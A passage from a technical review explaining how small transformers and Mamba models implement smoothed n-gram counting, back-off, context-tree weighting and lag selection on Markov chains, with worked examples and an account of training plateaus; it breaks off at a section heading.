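Language modellers developed two well-known ways of falling back on shorter contexts long before transformers. Let p_i(m) be the counting estimate for token m that uses only the last i tokens, so that p_0 is the single-token frequency. Jelinek–Mercer interpolation, from 1980, averages the estimates of every length:

λ_0 p_0(m) + λ_1 p_1(m) + … + λ_k p_k(m).

The weights λ add up to 1 and are the same for every sequence. Modellers usually tune them on text left out of the counts.

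In its simplest form, Katz back-off (1987) predicts from a single context length. It uses the full context if that has occurred before, and otherwise drops the oldest token and tries again. The complete method also moves a little probability from tokens that have followed a context to tokens that have not, dividing it in proportion to their estimates from the next shorter context.

The running example, A B A C A B B A, shows the difference when treated as an order-2 chain. The current context is B A, which appeared once before and was followed by C.

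| Prediction for the next token | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting after B A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting after A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Single-token frequencies | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Interpolation with weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Add-one smoothing after B A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Back-off without Katz's redistribution would predict C with certainty, because B A has occurred.

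### Weighting every past context by its overlap

In the circuit with one copying head per context token, an exact match gets the highest score, and a partial match gets a lower score that is still above zero. Most analyses let the attention scale grow until the partial matches disappear. D'Angelo and colleagues worked out what the circuit computes at ordinary scales. They prove that a two-layer attention-only transformer, with k heads in the first layer and one in the second, can give token m the probability

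( e^κ / V + Σ_M e^β(M) N_M(m) ) / ( e^κ + Σ_M e^β(M) N_M ).

The symbols mean the following:

- A lag is a distance back in the context. Lag 1 is the most recent token and lag k is the oldest.
- M is a set of lags. The sums run over all 2^k possible sets, including the empty one.
- N_M(m) is the number of positions that hold token m and whose preceding context agrees with the current context at exactly the lags in M. N_M is the total over all tokens. If M contains every lag, N_M(m) is the ordinary count N(u, m).
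- β_r is the score that agreement at lag r adds, and β(M) is the sum of β_r over the lags in M.
- κ is the score of a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a fixed token that many models place before every input. Without one, the two e^κ terms disappear.

Each past position therefore adds weight to the token it holds, and that weight grows exponentially with the overlap between its context and the current one. In the running example, six positions have two preceding tokens to compare with B A.

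| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token it votes for | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Two tokens before it | A B | B A | A C | C A | A B | B B |
| Lags that agree with B A | none | 1 and 2 | none | 1 | none | 2 |
| Weight of the vote | 1 | e^(β₁+β₂) | 1 | e^β₁ | 1 | e^β₂ |

With the same β at both lags and no BOS token, the predictions are as follows.

| Output for | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β → ∞ |
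| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |

At β = 1, the output is close to the 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 that add-one smoothing gives, although the circuit does not add a constant to the counts.

### The same average as a mixture of context lengths

The overlap formula is also a form of interpolation. To see this, set all the β_r to the same value β, leave out the BOS token and write γ for e^β − 1. A position whose context agrees at s lags has weight e^(βs), which is (1 + γ)^s. For s = 2, multiplying out gives

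1 + γ + γ + γ².

Each subset of the two agreeing lags gives one term: 1 for the empty set, γ for each lag alone and γ² for both. In general, a position contributes γ^|M| for every subset M of its agreeing lags, where |M| is the number of lags in M.

Now collect the terms by M instead of by position. Let K_M(m) be the number of positions that hold m and whose contexts agree with the current one at least at the lags in M, whatever happens at the others. The output becomes

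Σ_M γ^|M| K_M(m) / Σ_M γ^|M| K_M.

The ratio K_M(m)/K_M is a counting estimate: the frequency of m after contexts that share tokens with the current context at the lags in M. The head therefore averages the counting estimates for all subsets M of the lags, with weights proportional to γ^|M| K_M. For k = 1, this is the average of bigram and single-token estimates that an order-1 matching head computes.

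In the running example, K_M is 1 for both lags together, 2 for each lag alone and 6 for the empty set. At β = 1, the estimate that uses both context tokens has 19% of the total weight, the two that use one token have 43% between them, and the one that uses none has 38%. At β = 4, these shares become 93%, 7% and 0.2%.

D'Angelo and colleagues point out two differences from Jelinek–Mercer interpolation. First, the weights depend on the counts in each sequence. If the full context has never occurred, its K_M is zero and the shorter contexts share all the weight, so the head backs off without a separate rule. Second, the head includes non-adjacent matches. For the context B A, Jelinek–Mercer uses B A, A and the empty context, while the head also uses positions that follow a B and then any token. At order 8, the head combines 256 estimates, compared with 9 for Jelinek–Mercer.

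Non-adjacent matches also matter in the limit of large β, which the paper compares to Katz back-off. If the running example continues with another A, the context becomes A A, which has no earlier successor. Back-off would use the four tokens that have followed an A and predict A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A head with equal scales at both lags would select every position that matches at one lag, recent or older, and predict A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

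A single head cannot remove the estimate based on the older token alone without also removing the estimate based on both tokens. If the two lags have different scales, with γ₁ = e^β₁ − 1 and γ₂ = e^β₂ − 1, then the estimates based on both tokens, the recent token, the older token and no token have factors γ₁γ₂, γ₁, γ₂ and 1, so setting γ₂ to zero would remove both estimates that use the older token. But a head with γ₁ = 50 and γ₂ = 2 has factors 100, 50, 2 and 1, which is close to interpolation without the estimate based on the older token alone.

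The remaining choice is how large β should be. For independent rows, the paper extends the approximate order-1 value, at which leaked attention does the work of add-α smoothing, to any order:

β ≈ ln( 1 + V / ( (1 + αV^(k+1)/(T − k − 1))^(1/k) − 1 ) ).

For the eight-token example, this gives a β of about 1.09 and a prediction of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.50. For order 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, β should be about 1.6 at length 32, 2.0 at length 64 and 4.4 at length 1,024. At length 64, exact matches have about a third of the weight, the same as their average share under add-one smoothing.

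Partial matches help even when the rows are independent and what followed C A carries no information about what will follow B A. This is because their average is nearly uniform. An entry of a random five-token row typically differs from 0.2 by about 0.16, but the average over 25 equally common rows typically differs by only about 0.03. The partial matches therefore do roughly what the constant in add-α smoothing does. Above order 1, the derivation also assumes that all contexts are about equally common, so the value of β is a rougher approximation than at order 1.

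### How attention to a BOS token adds pseudo-counts

A BOS token provides the uniform part. In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, its vector has 1/V in every token slot, so it gets the same score whatever the current context is. A bonus that depends on position raises this score to κ. When the head attends to the BOS token, it adds the same probability to every token in the vocabulary.

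The right score for add-α smoothing is

κ = kβ + ln(αV).

An exact match scores kβ, so the BOS token has αV times the weight of an exact match. It divides this weight equally among the V tokens in the vocabulary, giving each the equivalent of α extra matches. As β grows, the weight on partial matches vanishes, and the output tends to (N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + αV).

For the running example at order 1, with α = 1, the score is β + ln 3. The BOS token then has the same weight as three matches, one for each of the three tokens. This raises the counts from 0, 2 and 1 to 1, 3 and 2, and their total from 3 to 6.

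| Output for | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1/3 |

This also makes the output depend on the number of matches, which averaging alone would discard, because the BOS token's share of the attention shrinks as matches accumulate. That share is αV/(N(u) + αV). With a vocabulary of three tokens and α = 1, it is 3/4 after one match and about 3% after a hundred.

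A BOS token is more practical than partial matches for imitating add-α smoothing because the difference between its score and that of an exact match is always ln(αV), whereas the β that partial matches need changes with the length of the sequence. With three tokens and α = 0.1, a prior that favours lopsided rows, the BOS score would be 1.2 below that of an exact match. However, the construction adds its bonus at the distance between the last position and the first, so it works only for the last prediction in sequences of one length. A network that predicts at every position would need another way to recognise the BOS token, such as an entry in its vector that no other token has.

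*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) found the same role for the BOS token in one-layer models trained to state how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten, with a vocabulary of 32. With softmax attention and no BOS token, the models came close to perfect accuracy only if the feedforward block had at least as many hidden neurons as there were tokens in the vocabulary. With a BOS token, a model with two hidden neurons reached 99.9%. Its attention to the BOS token varied with the count, and the feedforward block computed the count from that attention alone. The models learned the BOS vector during training, so training can discover this use of the token.

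### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both kinds of smoothing on order-2 chains with five tokens, using two priors. Under the independent prior, each of the 25 rows is a separate draw from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Under the hierarchical prior, rows resemble one another. This prior first draws a base distribution, then a row for each single token, centred on the base, and then a row for each pair of tokens, centred on the row for the pair's more recent token. A strength parameter, which they set to 5 for both single tokens and pairs, controls how closely each row follows the distribution it is centred on.

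If the parent row q is known, the best prediction is (N(u, m) + 5q(m)) / (N(u) + 5). This is like add-α smoothing, except that the five pseudo-counts are divided in proportion to q instead of equally. In practice, the predictor has to estimate q from the same sequence, and no simple formula gives the Bayes-optimal prediction.

They compared three kinds of model:

- The construction uses the weights from the proof. Only the attention scales are trainable, or the formula for β sets them.
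- The trained simplified model has the same architecture, with one-hot tokens, no MLPs and a separate block for each head's output, but training adjusts its weights.
- The standard transformer has two layers, vectors of length 64, an MLP, layer normalisation and learned embeddings.

The models were trained for a million steps, with the loss applied only to the last token. They were evaluated by the KL divergence between their predictions and the true row of the transition matrix.

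Under the independent prior and without a BOS token, the construction with β = 100 followed raw counting and did badly on short sequences. With β set by the formula, its divergence approached that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the trained models behaved the same way. With a BOS token, the trained models and even the construction with β = 100 came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

Under the hierarchical prior, all three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat add-α smoothing for every fixed α that the paper tried. The construction matched the fully trained networks with only two trainable parameters, β₁ and β₂, which suggests that overlap weighting accounts for most of what those networks do. The comparison doesn't include a Bayes-optimal curve for this prior, so it doesn't show how much better a model could do.

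The attention patterns support this interpretation. With independent rows, a trained model without a BOS token spreads its attention over exact and partial matches, while one with a BOS token attends to exact matches and that token. With hierarchical rows, the models attend to partial matches even when a BOS token is available, which makes sense because partial matches are informative. The standard transformer has the same pattern, and its first-layer heads copy the tokens at lags 1 and 2.

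Some of this agreement was built in. The BOS vector was fixed at the construction's uniform vector, so the model only had to learn how much to attend to it. In the model trained without a BOS token, the first layer also started with the copying heads in place. The second layer, which does the matching, started with no such structure, so its agreement with the construction is stronger evidence.

Under the hierarchical prior, the learned β₁ was larger than β₂, so a match on the most recent token counted for more than a match on the older one. With β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, the running example gives 0.14 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.61 for C. B is ahead of A because B followed C A, which shares its most recent token with B A, while A followed B B, which shares only the older token. The paper's explanation for the larger β₁ is that contexts with the same most recent token have the same parent row, while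 contexts that share only the older token usually do not. A larger β₁ also brings the head closer to interpolation over recent tokens, though the head cannot ignore matches on the older token altogether. The circuit that packs the whole context into one vector has the opposite bias, because its closest inexact matches share the older tokens.

D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that this ordering is optimal. The BOS formula reproduces the Bayes-optimal predictor for independent rows in the limit of large β, but they leave open which finite values of β and κ minimise the expected loss under either the independent or the hierarchical prior.

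*Learning Source Structure* compares transformers with a Bayes-optimal predictor on a related task, in which all rows of the transition matrix are reshaped versions of one common distribution. When the current token was new, eight-layer transformers were within 0.015 bits of the Bayes-optimal loss in every condition. Falling back on smoothed single-token frequencies was nearly as good when the rows stayed close to the common distribution. When the rows were most lopsided, the loss from this fallback was 0.211 bits above the optimum after 64 tokens, compared with 0.012 bits for one of the transformers. The transformers must therefore use more than single-token frequencies, although the measurements do not show which circuit they use.

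The same fallback hurts predictions when the rows have nothing in common and the right guess is uniform. After 64 tokens, single-token frequencies were 0.337 bits worse than the uniform guess in this case.

### Mamba keeps the counts themselves

Attention needs a BOS token or partial matches because it averages before later computation can use the counts. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, avoids this problem because it processes tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size state instead of looking back over the sequence. Bondaschi and colleagues trained it on Markov chains with independent rows and found that a single layer learned add-one smoothing at every order they tried. Two-layer transformers also approximated the optimal predictor, but less closely.

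Mamba's state is a matrix. At each step, the network multiplies the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new matrix that depends on the last few tokens, which it sees through a short sliding window (a convolution). If the factor stays at 1 and the window covers two tokens, every transition from i to j adds the same matrix each time it happens. The state then amounts to a table of transition counts. After the running example, the table is:

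| From | to A | to B | to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The current token, A, selects the first row. The token's vector also reaches the output directly, which adds α to every entry. With α = 1, the entries become 1, 3 and 2, and dividing them by their sum gives exactly add-one smoothing. The proof covers order 1 and, like the proofs for attention, replaces the final softmax with this division.

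Trained networks behave much like the construction. The factor stays close to 1, only the counts for the current token reach the output, and the constant converges to 1. The window has to cover at least k + 1 tokens. Without such a window, one-layer Mamba failed at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the network needed a second layer. Transformers with a convolution added to their queries, keys and values solved the task with one layer, with the convolution replacing the previous-token head.

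The prior matters most while counts are small, and Mamba learns it too. When Bondaschi and colleagues trained on binary chains from one half of the range of transition probabilities and tested on the other half, the prediction differed from add-one smoothing by 0.378 after one token, 0.098 after 50 and 0.001 after 300. The chains in their main experiments had independent rows, so those results don't show whether Mamba also learns to fall back on shorter contexts.

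Storing the counts has a price at high orders. A recurrent network can't look back, and it doesn't know which context will come next, so it has to keep a row for every context. For binary chains, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a recurrent network of any depth whose predictions are always within ε of add-one smoothing needs a state of at least

2^k (1 − 3ε) log₂(1/ε)

bits. At order 8 with ε = 0.1, that is about 600 bits, and each further token of context doubles it. A transformer can return to the sequence once the context is known, so the length of its vectors has to grow only in proportion to k.

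## What happens when the model does not know how many past tokens matter?

The matching circuits in the earlier sections compare a fixed number of past tokens, which suits a chain of fixed order. In ordinary text, the number of past tokens that matter varies. After "in a wide", the next word is probably "variety" whatever came earlier, while the last item in a long list may depend on how the list began.

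### Chains with a variable memory

In a variable-order Markov chain, the recent tokens themselves determine how far back the next token depends. A context tree describes such a chain. Here is a small one over three tokens:

```
no context
├── B          has its own row
├── C          has its own row
└── A
    ├── A A    has its own row
    ├── B A    has its own row
    └── C A    has its own row
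```

If the last token is B or C, nothing before it matters. If it is A, the token before it matters too. Each leaf (end point) of the tree has its own row of next-token probabilities, so this chain has five rows and ten free probabilities, against 18 for a full order-2 chain. The reduction grows quickly with depth. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a three-token vocabulary that depends on up to five past tokens but has only 13 leaves, so it needs 26 free probabilities instead of the 486 in a full order-5 chain.

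Counting with a fixed context length works badly on these chains. A head that always matches two tokens eventually converges on the right row, but after a B it splits its counts among A B, B B and C B, although all three have the same row. A head that matches only one token never predicts correctly after an A, because it averages three different rows. The predictor has to infer the shape of the tree from the same sequence it uses to estimate the rows.

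### Context-tree weighting

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published a solution in 1995 for data compression, which requires good prediction because a compressor needs about −log₂ p bits to store a token to which it gave probability p. Their algorithm, context-tree weighting, averages over every tree up to a maximum depth D instead of picking one. With a vocabulary of three tokens and D = 5, there are more than 10²⁴ such trees, too many to list.

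The average needs a prior over trees. Starting from the root, each node becomes a leaf with probability ρ and otherwise splits into V children. Nodes at depth D are always leaves. Each leaf then draws its row from a Dirichlet distribution, as before.

1. **Count.** For every context s of up to D tokens, count how often each token followed it.
2. **Estimate.** For each context, compute P_e(s), the probability of exactly the successors it has had, on the assumption that s is a leaf. This is the product of the add-α predictions along the way. With α = 1, if C and then B followed A, the product is 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12.
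3. **Blend.** Set P_w(s) = P_e(s) at depth D. Then work back to the root with

P_w(s) = ρ · P_e(s) + (1 − ρ) · (product of P_w over the V children of s).

The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers the trees that look further back.

The running example is A B A C A B B A, with D = 2, ρ = 1/2 and α = 1. The first two tokens serve only as context, which leaves six transitions.

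| Context | Successors | Stop here (P_e) | Look further back | Blend (P_w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | C, B | 1/12 | 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9 | 7/72 |
| B | A, B, A | 1/30 | 1/12 · 1/3 = 1/36 | 11/360 |
| C | A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| none | A, C, A, B, B, A | 1/1,680 | 7/72 · 11/360 · 1/3 ≈ 1/1,010 | ≈ 1/1,261 |

For context A, looking one token further back means treating B A and C A as separate leaves. Each has had one successor, which has probability 1/3. A A has had no successor, so it contributes a factor of 1.

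Kontoyiannis and colleagues prove that the value at the root is exactly the probability of the sequence, averaged over all trees and all rows. The probability of a candidate next token is therefore the root value recomputed with that token appended, divided by the old root value. Only the D + 1 contexts that end at the current position change, so the update takes no more computation at token 10,000 than at token 10.

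*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024; final version 2026) rewrites the same prediction in a form that suits a transformer better, as a weighted average of the add-α predictions from the current contexts of length 0 to D. In the example, stopping at the root accounts for 37.5% of the root's value. The remaining 62.5% passes to context A, where stopping has a share of 3/7 and looking further back has 4/7.

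| Context | Weight | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.375 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| A | 0.268 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| B A | 0.357 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Six transitions reveal little about the tree, so the weights are spread out, but they sharpen with more data. Suppose A has been followed by six B's and six C's, and that A was preceded by B in half of these cases and by C in the other half. If C always followed B A and B always followed C A, separate rows for the two contexts give the data 107 times the probability that a single row does, and looking further back gets 99% of the weight at that node. If each context was instead followed by three B's and three C's, the single row gives the data 3.7 times the probability that separate rows do, and stopping at A gets 79% of the weight. The longer contexts get less weight here even though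 the formula has no explicit penalty for them, because each row has to be estimated from scratch, which lowers the probability given to the data at every early prediction.

### How close trained transformers come

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by 20,000 random context trees over a three-token vocabulary, then tested them on new trees. In their main comparison, trees were up to five tokens deep and sequences had 1,536 tokens. With the right prior, context-tree weighting is Bayes-optimal for this task, so no predictor can do better on average.

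One-layer models did only slightly better than single-token frequencies. Models with two or more layers stayed close to context-tree weighting over the whole sequence. Adding more layers brought small gains, which levelled off at about four layers. These results come from loss curves, without figures for the remaining gaps.

The trained models also beat two older methods that fall back on shorter contexts. Prediction by partial matching reserves some probability for an "escape" to the next shorter context. In the running example, C has followed B A once, so the basic version gives C and the escape a probability of 1/2 each. Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a fixed amount from every positive count and gives the freed probability to the shorter context. Both methods rely on the longest context once they have observed it enough, so setting the maximum order too low leaves a permanent error and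 setting it too high wastes data. The comparison favours the transformers because Zhou and colleagues tuned Kneser–Ney but not prediction by partial matching, and because the transformers learned the prior over trees in training, while neither older method has access to it.

Attention-only models did considerably worse than both context-tree weighting and a full four-layer transformer. On fixed-order chains, by contrast, attention alone comes close to the optimum.

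### Why this task needs actual counts

With a fixed order, the predictor mostly needs the conditional frequencies, and a BOS token can supply the smoothing. With an unknown tree, it must also decide how much to trust each context length, which depends on the number of observations. In both the eight-token example and the first twelve-successor case, C followed B A every time and B followed C A every time. The frequencies are identical, but the weight on looking further back at context A is 57% in one case and 99% in the other. Softmax attention outputs the frequencies, but its normalization removes the counts needed to set this weight.

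Zhou and colleagues recover the counts from a second set of frequencies. A matching head can output the frequencies of the tokens that came before the matched context as well as those that came after it. In the running example, seven tokens have a successor, 3/7 of those are A's, and a B precedes 1/3 of those A's. Multiplying gives 7 · 3/7 · 1/3 = 1, the number of times B A has had a successor. The MLP does this multiplication, which would explain why attention-only models struggle.

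Their full construction uses D + 2 layers:

- Layer 1 has D heads, which copy the last D tokens into every position.
- Layer 2 has up to D + 1 matching heads, one for each context length from 0 to D. They collect the frequencies in both directions, and the MLP turns these into add-α predictions and the logarithm of each P_e.
- Each of the remaining D layers moves one level up the tree. To blend at context A, the network needs the values for A A, B A and C A, but the current position holds only the value for its own context. So each layer has V heads, one per possible older token, which fetch the missing values from other positions.

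The number of layers does not depend on the length of the sequence, because the model runs the recursion for all positions in parallel. But the MLP has to be wide enough to approximate a complicated function, and the proof gives no practical upper bound on that width.

For D = 5 the construction needs seven layers, but the trained models stopped improving at four, so they probably approximate the weights without running the full recursion. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by fixing the first two attention layers to their construction and training only the last MLP and the output layer. Given frequencies in both directions, this hybrid did as well as one that received the exact counts, and about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer. Without the counts it did only modestly worse in this experiment, though exact counts are still necessary for the optimum.

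The attention maps are consistent with this account. Some early heads attend to positions a fixed few steps back, and some later heads attend to positions where the last three tokens occurred before. Other later heads do the same for different lengths. However, the weights on the matches are uneven, which the construction doesn't predict, and no interventions tested what the heads contribute.

### Choosing a lag

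A different kind of uncertainty arises when the next token depends on a single past token at an unknown distance. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, used one transition matrix for all sequences, so the model could store it in its weights. Each sequence had its own lag, for example 1, 2 or 3, and the next token depended only on the token that many steps back. Any such sequence is also an order-3 chain, but counting what follows each three-token context would give very poor estimates, because five tokens produce 125 such contexts and each sequence had only 128 tokens.

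Their proposed circuit has three attention layers. At each position, the first layer scores every candidate lag by how well it explains the token there. For example, suppose a sequence from the three-token chain at the start of this report contains C A B. With a lag of 1, B depends on A and has probability 0.6, and with a lag of 2, it depends on C and has probability 0.1. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.86 and 0.14. The second layer averages the shares over the sequence, using one head per lag to keep them separate. The third attends to the token at the lag with the highest average, and the output matrix looks up that token's row. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion call the last step a selective induction head, because the position it copies from depends on the evidence in the sequence.

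The Bayes-optimal predictor weights each lag by its posterior probability, which depends on the product of the transition probabilities. The circuit averages shares instead, so the two can disagree. For example, a single impossible transition permanently rules out a lag under Bayes' rule but only adds a zero to the circuit's average. In a long sequence, the circuit finds the right lag only if the true lag has the highest expected share. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion prove that it does for two lags and a few other special cases, but support the general claim only with numerical checks.

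In their experiments, three-layer models matched the maximum-likelihood predictor, which commits to the single most probable lag. With two candidate lags, the trained models came closer to the Bayes-optimal average on short sequences, where committing to one lag early is a mistake. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads the researchers tried, and using more than three layers did not help. Attention in the first and third layers looked almost the same as in the construction. The second layer is less clear, because trained models with a single head there beat the single-head version of the construction by a method that the researchers could not interpret.

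### When the lag changes at every token

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) made the lag random within each sequence. Before every token, the source draws a lag according to hidden weights, for example 70% for lag 1, 20% for lag 2 and 10% for lag 3. The transition matrix is again the same for all sequences, so the model only has to infer the weights. The best prediction averages the rows for the different lags, using the expected value of each weight given the sequence. That expectation has no closed form, so they approximated it by random sampling.

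The transformer they construct gives lag g a weight proportional to

exp(β · average share of lag g),

where the shares are those of the selective head and β is a learned constant. A very large β would select one lag, and a moderate one mixes them. They prove that this formula is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that multiplies each weight by the exponential of its gradient and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The step starts from equal weights. They also prove that, when the evidence is weak, it agrees with the Bayes-optimal estimate to first order.

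Trained three-layer models with one head per layer performed like the one-step formula, close to Bayes-optimal on short sequences but further from optimal on long ones. This is probably because the average shares in the formula settle at fixed values as the sequence grows, and a single β cannot turn those into the right weights for every possible mixture. Five-layer models did about as well as two steps of mirror descent, with some variation between training runs. More steps do not always improve prediction, because running mirror descent to convergence gives the maximum-likelihood weights, which predict less well than the Bayesian average.

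The researchers trained with squared error on the last token's probabilities because an ordinary softmax output is poorly suited to this task. A selective head can copy one token and look up the logarithms of its row, but a mixture of rows requires the logarithm of an average, which a linear output layer cannot compute from the averaged tokens.

### Preferring the simpler chain

*In-Context Occam's Razor* again uses a new transition matrix for every sequence, but does not tell the model the chain's order. Half of the training sequences came from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains. An order-3 chain can reproduce any order-1 chain by using the same transition probabilities for every context that ends in the same token, so tetragram counting would predict both kinds correctly given a long enough sequence.

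The trained models didn't default to it. On new order-1 sequences of 300 tokens, their predictions were closest to bigram frequencies, and on order-3 sequences to tetragram frequencies. The explanation is the same as for the twelve successors of A. For a long sequence, the log-probability of the data under order k is approximately

(log-probability under the counting estimates) − V^k (V − 1)/2 · log T.

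With a vocabulary of three tokens, the penalty is 3 log T at order 1 and 27 log T at order 3. If the true order is 1, both orders fit about equally well, so the smaller penalty favors order 1. If the true order is 3, order 3 fits better by an amount proportional to T, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log T.

The researchers compared the model's predictions with raw n-gram frequencies, not with the Bayes-optimal mixture of the two orders, so they did not measure how far the predictions are from optimal. They constructed a two-layer transformer that computes the counting estimates for each order, but they did not identify a selection circuit or determine how a network weighs one order against the other.

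The preference for simpler chains comes from the training mixture. Models trained only on order-3 chains did not switch to bigram frequencies when given order-1 sequences. The models trained on orders 1 and 3 also had trouble with order-2 sequences, where their predictions were about equally far from trigram and tetragram frequencies. On order-4 sequences, they used tetragrams. Models learned bigram prediction even when order-1 chains were a tenth of the training data, but tetragrams became harder to learn as the share of order-1 chains rose.

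### Not knowing the kind of source

In *Learning Source Structure*, the order is always 1, but the relation between the rows of the transition matrix varies. In one experiment, even the type of relation was hidden from the model. Each sequence came from one of three 64-token families described in earlier sections: chains of paired parts, chains with independently drawn rows, and chains whose rows are reshaped versions of one common distribution. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the three families' predictions, weighting each by that family's posterior probability.

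After four tokens, when the family is still uncertain, two-layer transformers had an expected loss about 0.02 bits above the optimum. Four-layer models trained on the same sequences reduced this gap to 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in another. In the proposed algorithm, which follows from the form of the optimal predictor, attention selects and adds up the relevant statistics, and the feedforward blocks learn the function that turns them into a prediction. If the structure is hidden, the relevant statistics come from the whole sequence, not only from the current token's row. This is the proposed reason that two layers were too few when each sequence had its own hidden pairing of labels.

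## How does training find the counting circuit, and why does it appear suddenly?

The counting circuit consists of a previous-token head and a matching head, and neither improves the prediction without the other. A transformer starts training with neither head. Gradient descent has to build both through small weight changes, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, even though a small change to either head alone barely lowers the loss.

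### Plateaus and drops

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer models whose loss falls in stages. At first the models give every token the same probability. The loss then drops quickly to the level reached by predicting from single-token frequencies, and improves only slightly for a long time. A second sharp drop brings it close to the Bayes optimum.

On the plateau, the KL divergence between the model's output and the single-token predictor's falls nearly to zero, and it rises again only at the second drop in loss. This is better evidence than the loss alone that the model predicts from single-token frequencies there, since many poor predictors could have the same loss. The timing of the drops varies somewhat between random seeds.

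On order-2 chains, the three-headed models predict from single-token frequencies at the first loss plateau and from bigrams at the second, and the loss drops a final time when they learn to use trigrams. Edelman and colleagues report the same progression for longer contexts if the first layer has one head per context token, with each head learning to attend to a different distance.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit that their ten-token model uses during the plateau. The first attention layer attends almost evenly to the whole sequence, which produces the token frequencies, and the first MLP turns these into logits. Connections that carry the current token contribute little. The second attention layer, which later does the matching, is not part of this circuit.

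### Single-token prediction as an obstacle

Experiments by Edelman and colleagues help to decide whether the plateau is a step towards bigram prediction or a distraction from it. They trained models on chains whose tokens are all equally common, so that single-token frequencies are useless for prediction. During training, these models' loss on ordinary random chains fell in one drop instead of two. For chains with two tokens, they also varied the training distribution in steps, from chains where single-token frequencies are useless to chains where predicting from them is optimal. Models learned fastest, and without a long plateau, when the frequencies were useless.

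Changing the chains also changes what there is to learn about transitions, so a cleaner test compared two groups of models on four-token sequences. One group trained only on chains with equally common tokens, and the other trained on the same sequences plus extra ones, a quarter of the total, in which every token was drawn independently. Over ten seeds, the extra sequences, which made single-token prediction more useful, delayed the formation of the induction head. The comparison counted only the sequences that both groups shared, so the slower group had seen more data in total.

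### What the first two gradient steps do

To see where the delay comes from, Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps of gradient descent by hand in their simplified model without a softmax. For current token u, its output for token m is

Σ_i [token i is m] · Σ_d v_d · W(u, token i−d).

The first sum runs over positions i and the second over distances d ≥ 0. The weight v_d sets how much the first layer copies from d steps back, and W(u, a) is the score of a stored token a when the current token is u. If only v_1 is nonzero and W is 1 for equal tokens and 0 otherwise, the output is the bigram count N(u, m). If only v_0 is nonzero and W is 1 everywhere, the output is the number of m's so far.

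Suppose the v's all start out equal, and so do the entries of W. With two tokens and a flat prior, the first gradient step already moves W in the right direction, because the entries for equal tokens grow about four times as fast as the others. This is possible because a first layer that copies from every distance also copies the predecessor.

The distance weights change less helpfully. While W treats all stored tokens alike, the identity of the token at a given distance makes no difference. To leading order, the gradient on v_d is the advantage of single-token frequencies over a uniform guess, multiplied by the number of positions that have a token d steps back. This gradient is largest at distance 0 and falls quadratically with distance. A large v_0 with a nearly flat W is the single-token predictor, so this step also pushes the model towards the plateau. If both tokens are always equally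 common, the leading term vanishes, which fits the faster training on such chains.

At the second step, W favours equal tokens, so distance now matters and v_1 overtakes all the other distance weights. The matching layer therefore aligns first, which allows the copying layer to align with it.

The calculation also predicts that the weights for 3, 5 and 7 steps back grow, though they are useless in the finished circuit. In a chain where both tokens repeat with the same probability a, the quantity λ = 2a − 1 is positive if tokens tend to repeat and negative if they tend to alternate. With the tokens coded as +1 and −1, two tokens d steps apart have correlation λ^d, so the current token has correlation λ with the next one. If the token d steps before position i equals the current token, this suggests that the next token will equal the one at position i, with a strength proportional to λ^d ·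 λ = λ^(d+1). When d is odd, the exponent is even and the evidence points the same way in every chain, whereas for even d the evidence from repeating and alternating chains cancels out. Edelman and colleagues found this alternating pattern in the first layer of real transformers shortly before the second drop.

They also prove that two gradient steps can be enough to reach bigram counting, but only in a restricted setting. The proof assumes a two-token vocabulary and a margin loss instead of cross-entropy, and before the second step it switches the training data to chains whose two tokens are equally common and whose transition probabilities are near 1/2. The paper is also inconsistent about the learning rates. According to the main text, the first step needs the larger rate, which may explain the long second phase, but the proof uses a rate proportional to 1/T² for the first step and 1/T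 for the second. The simplified model can represent the single-token solution, but it spends little or no time at that level when trained normally. It therefore explains the order in which the layers align better than it explains the length of the plateau.

### Two numbers that grow together

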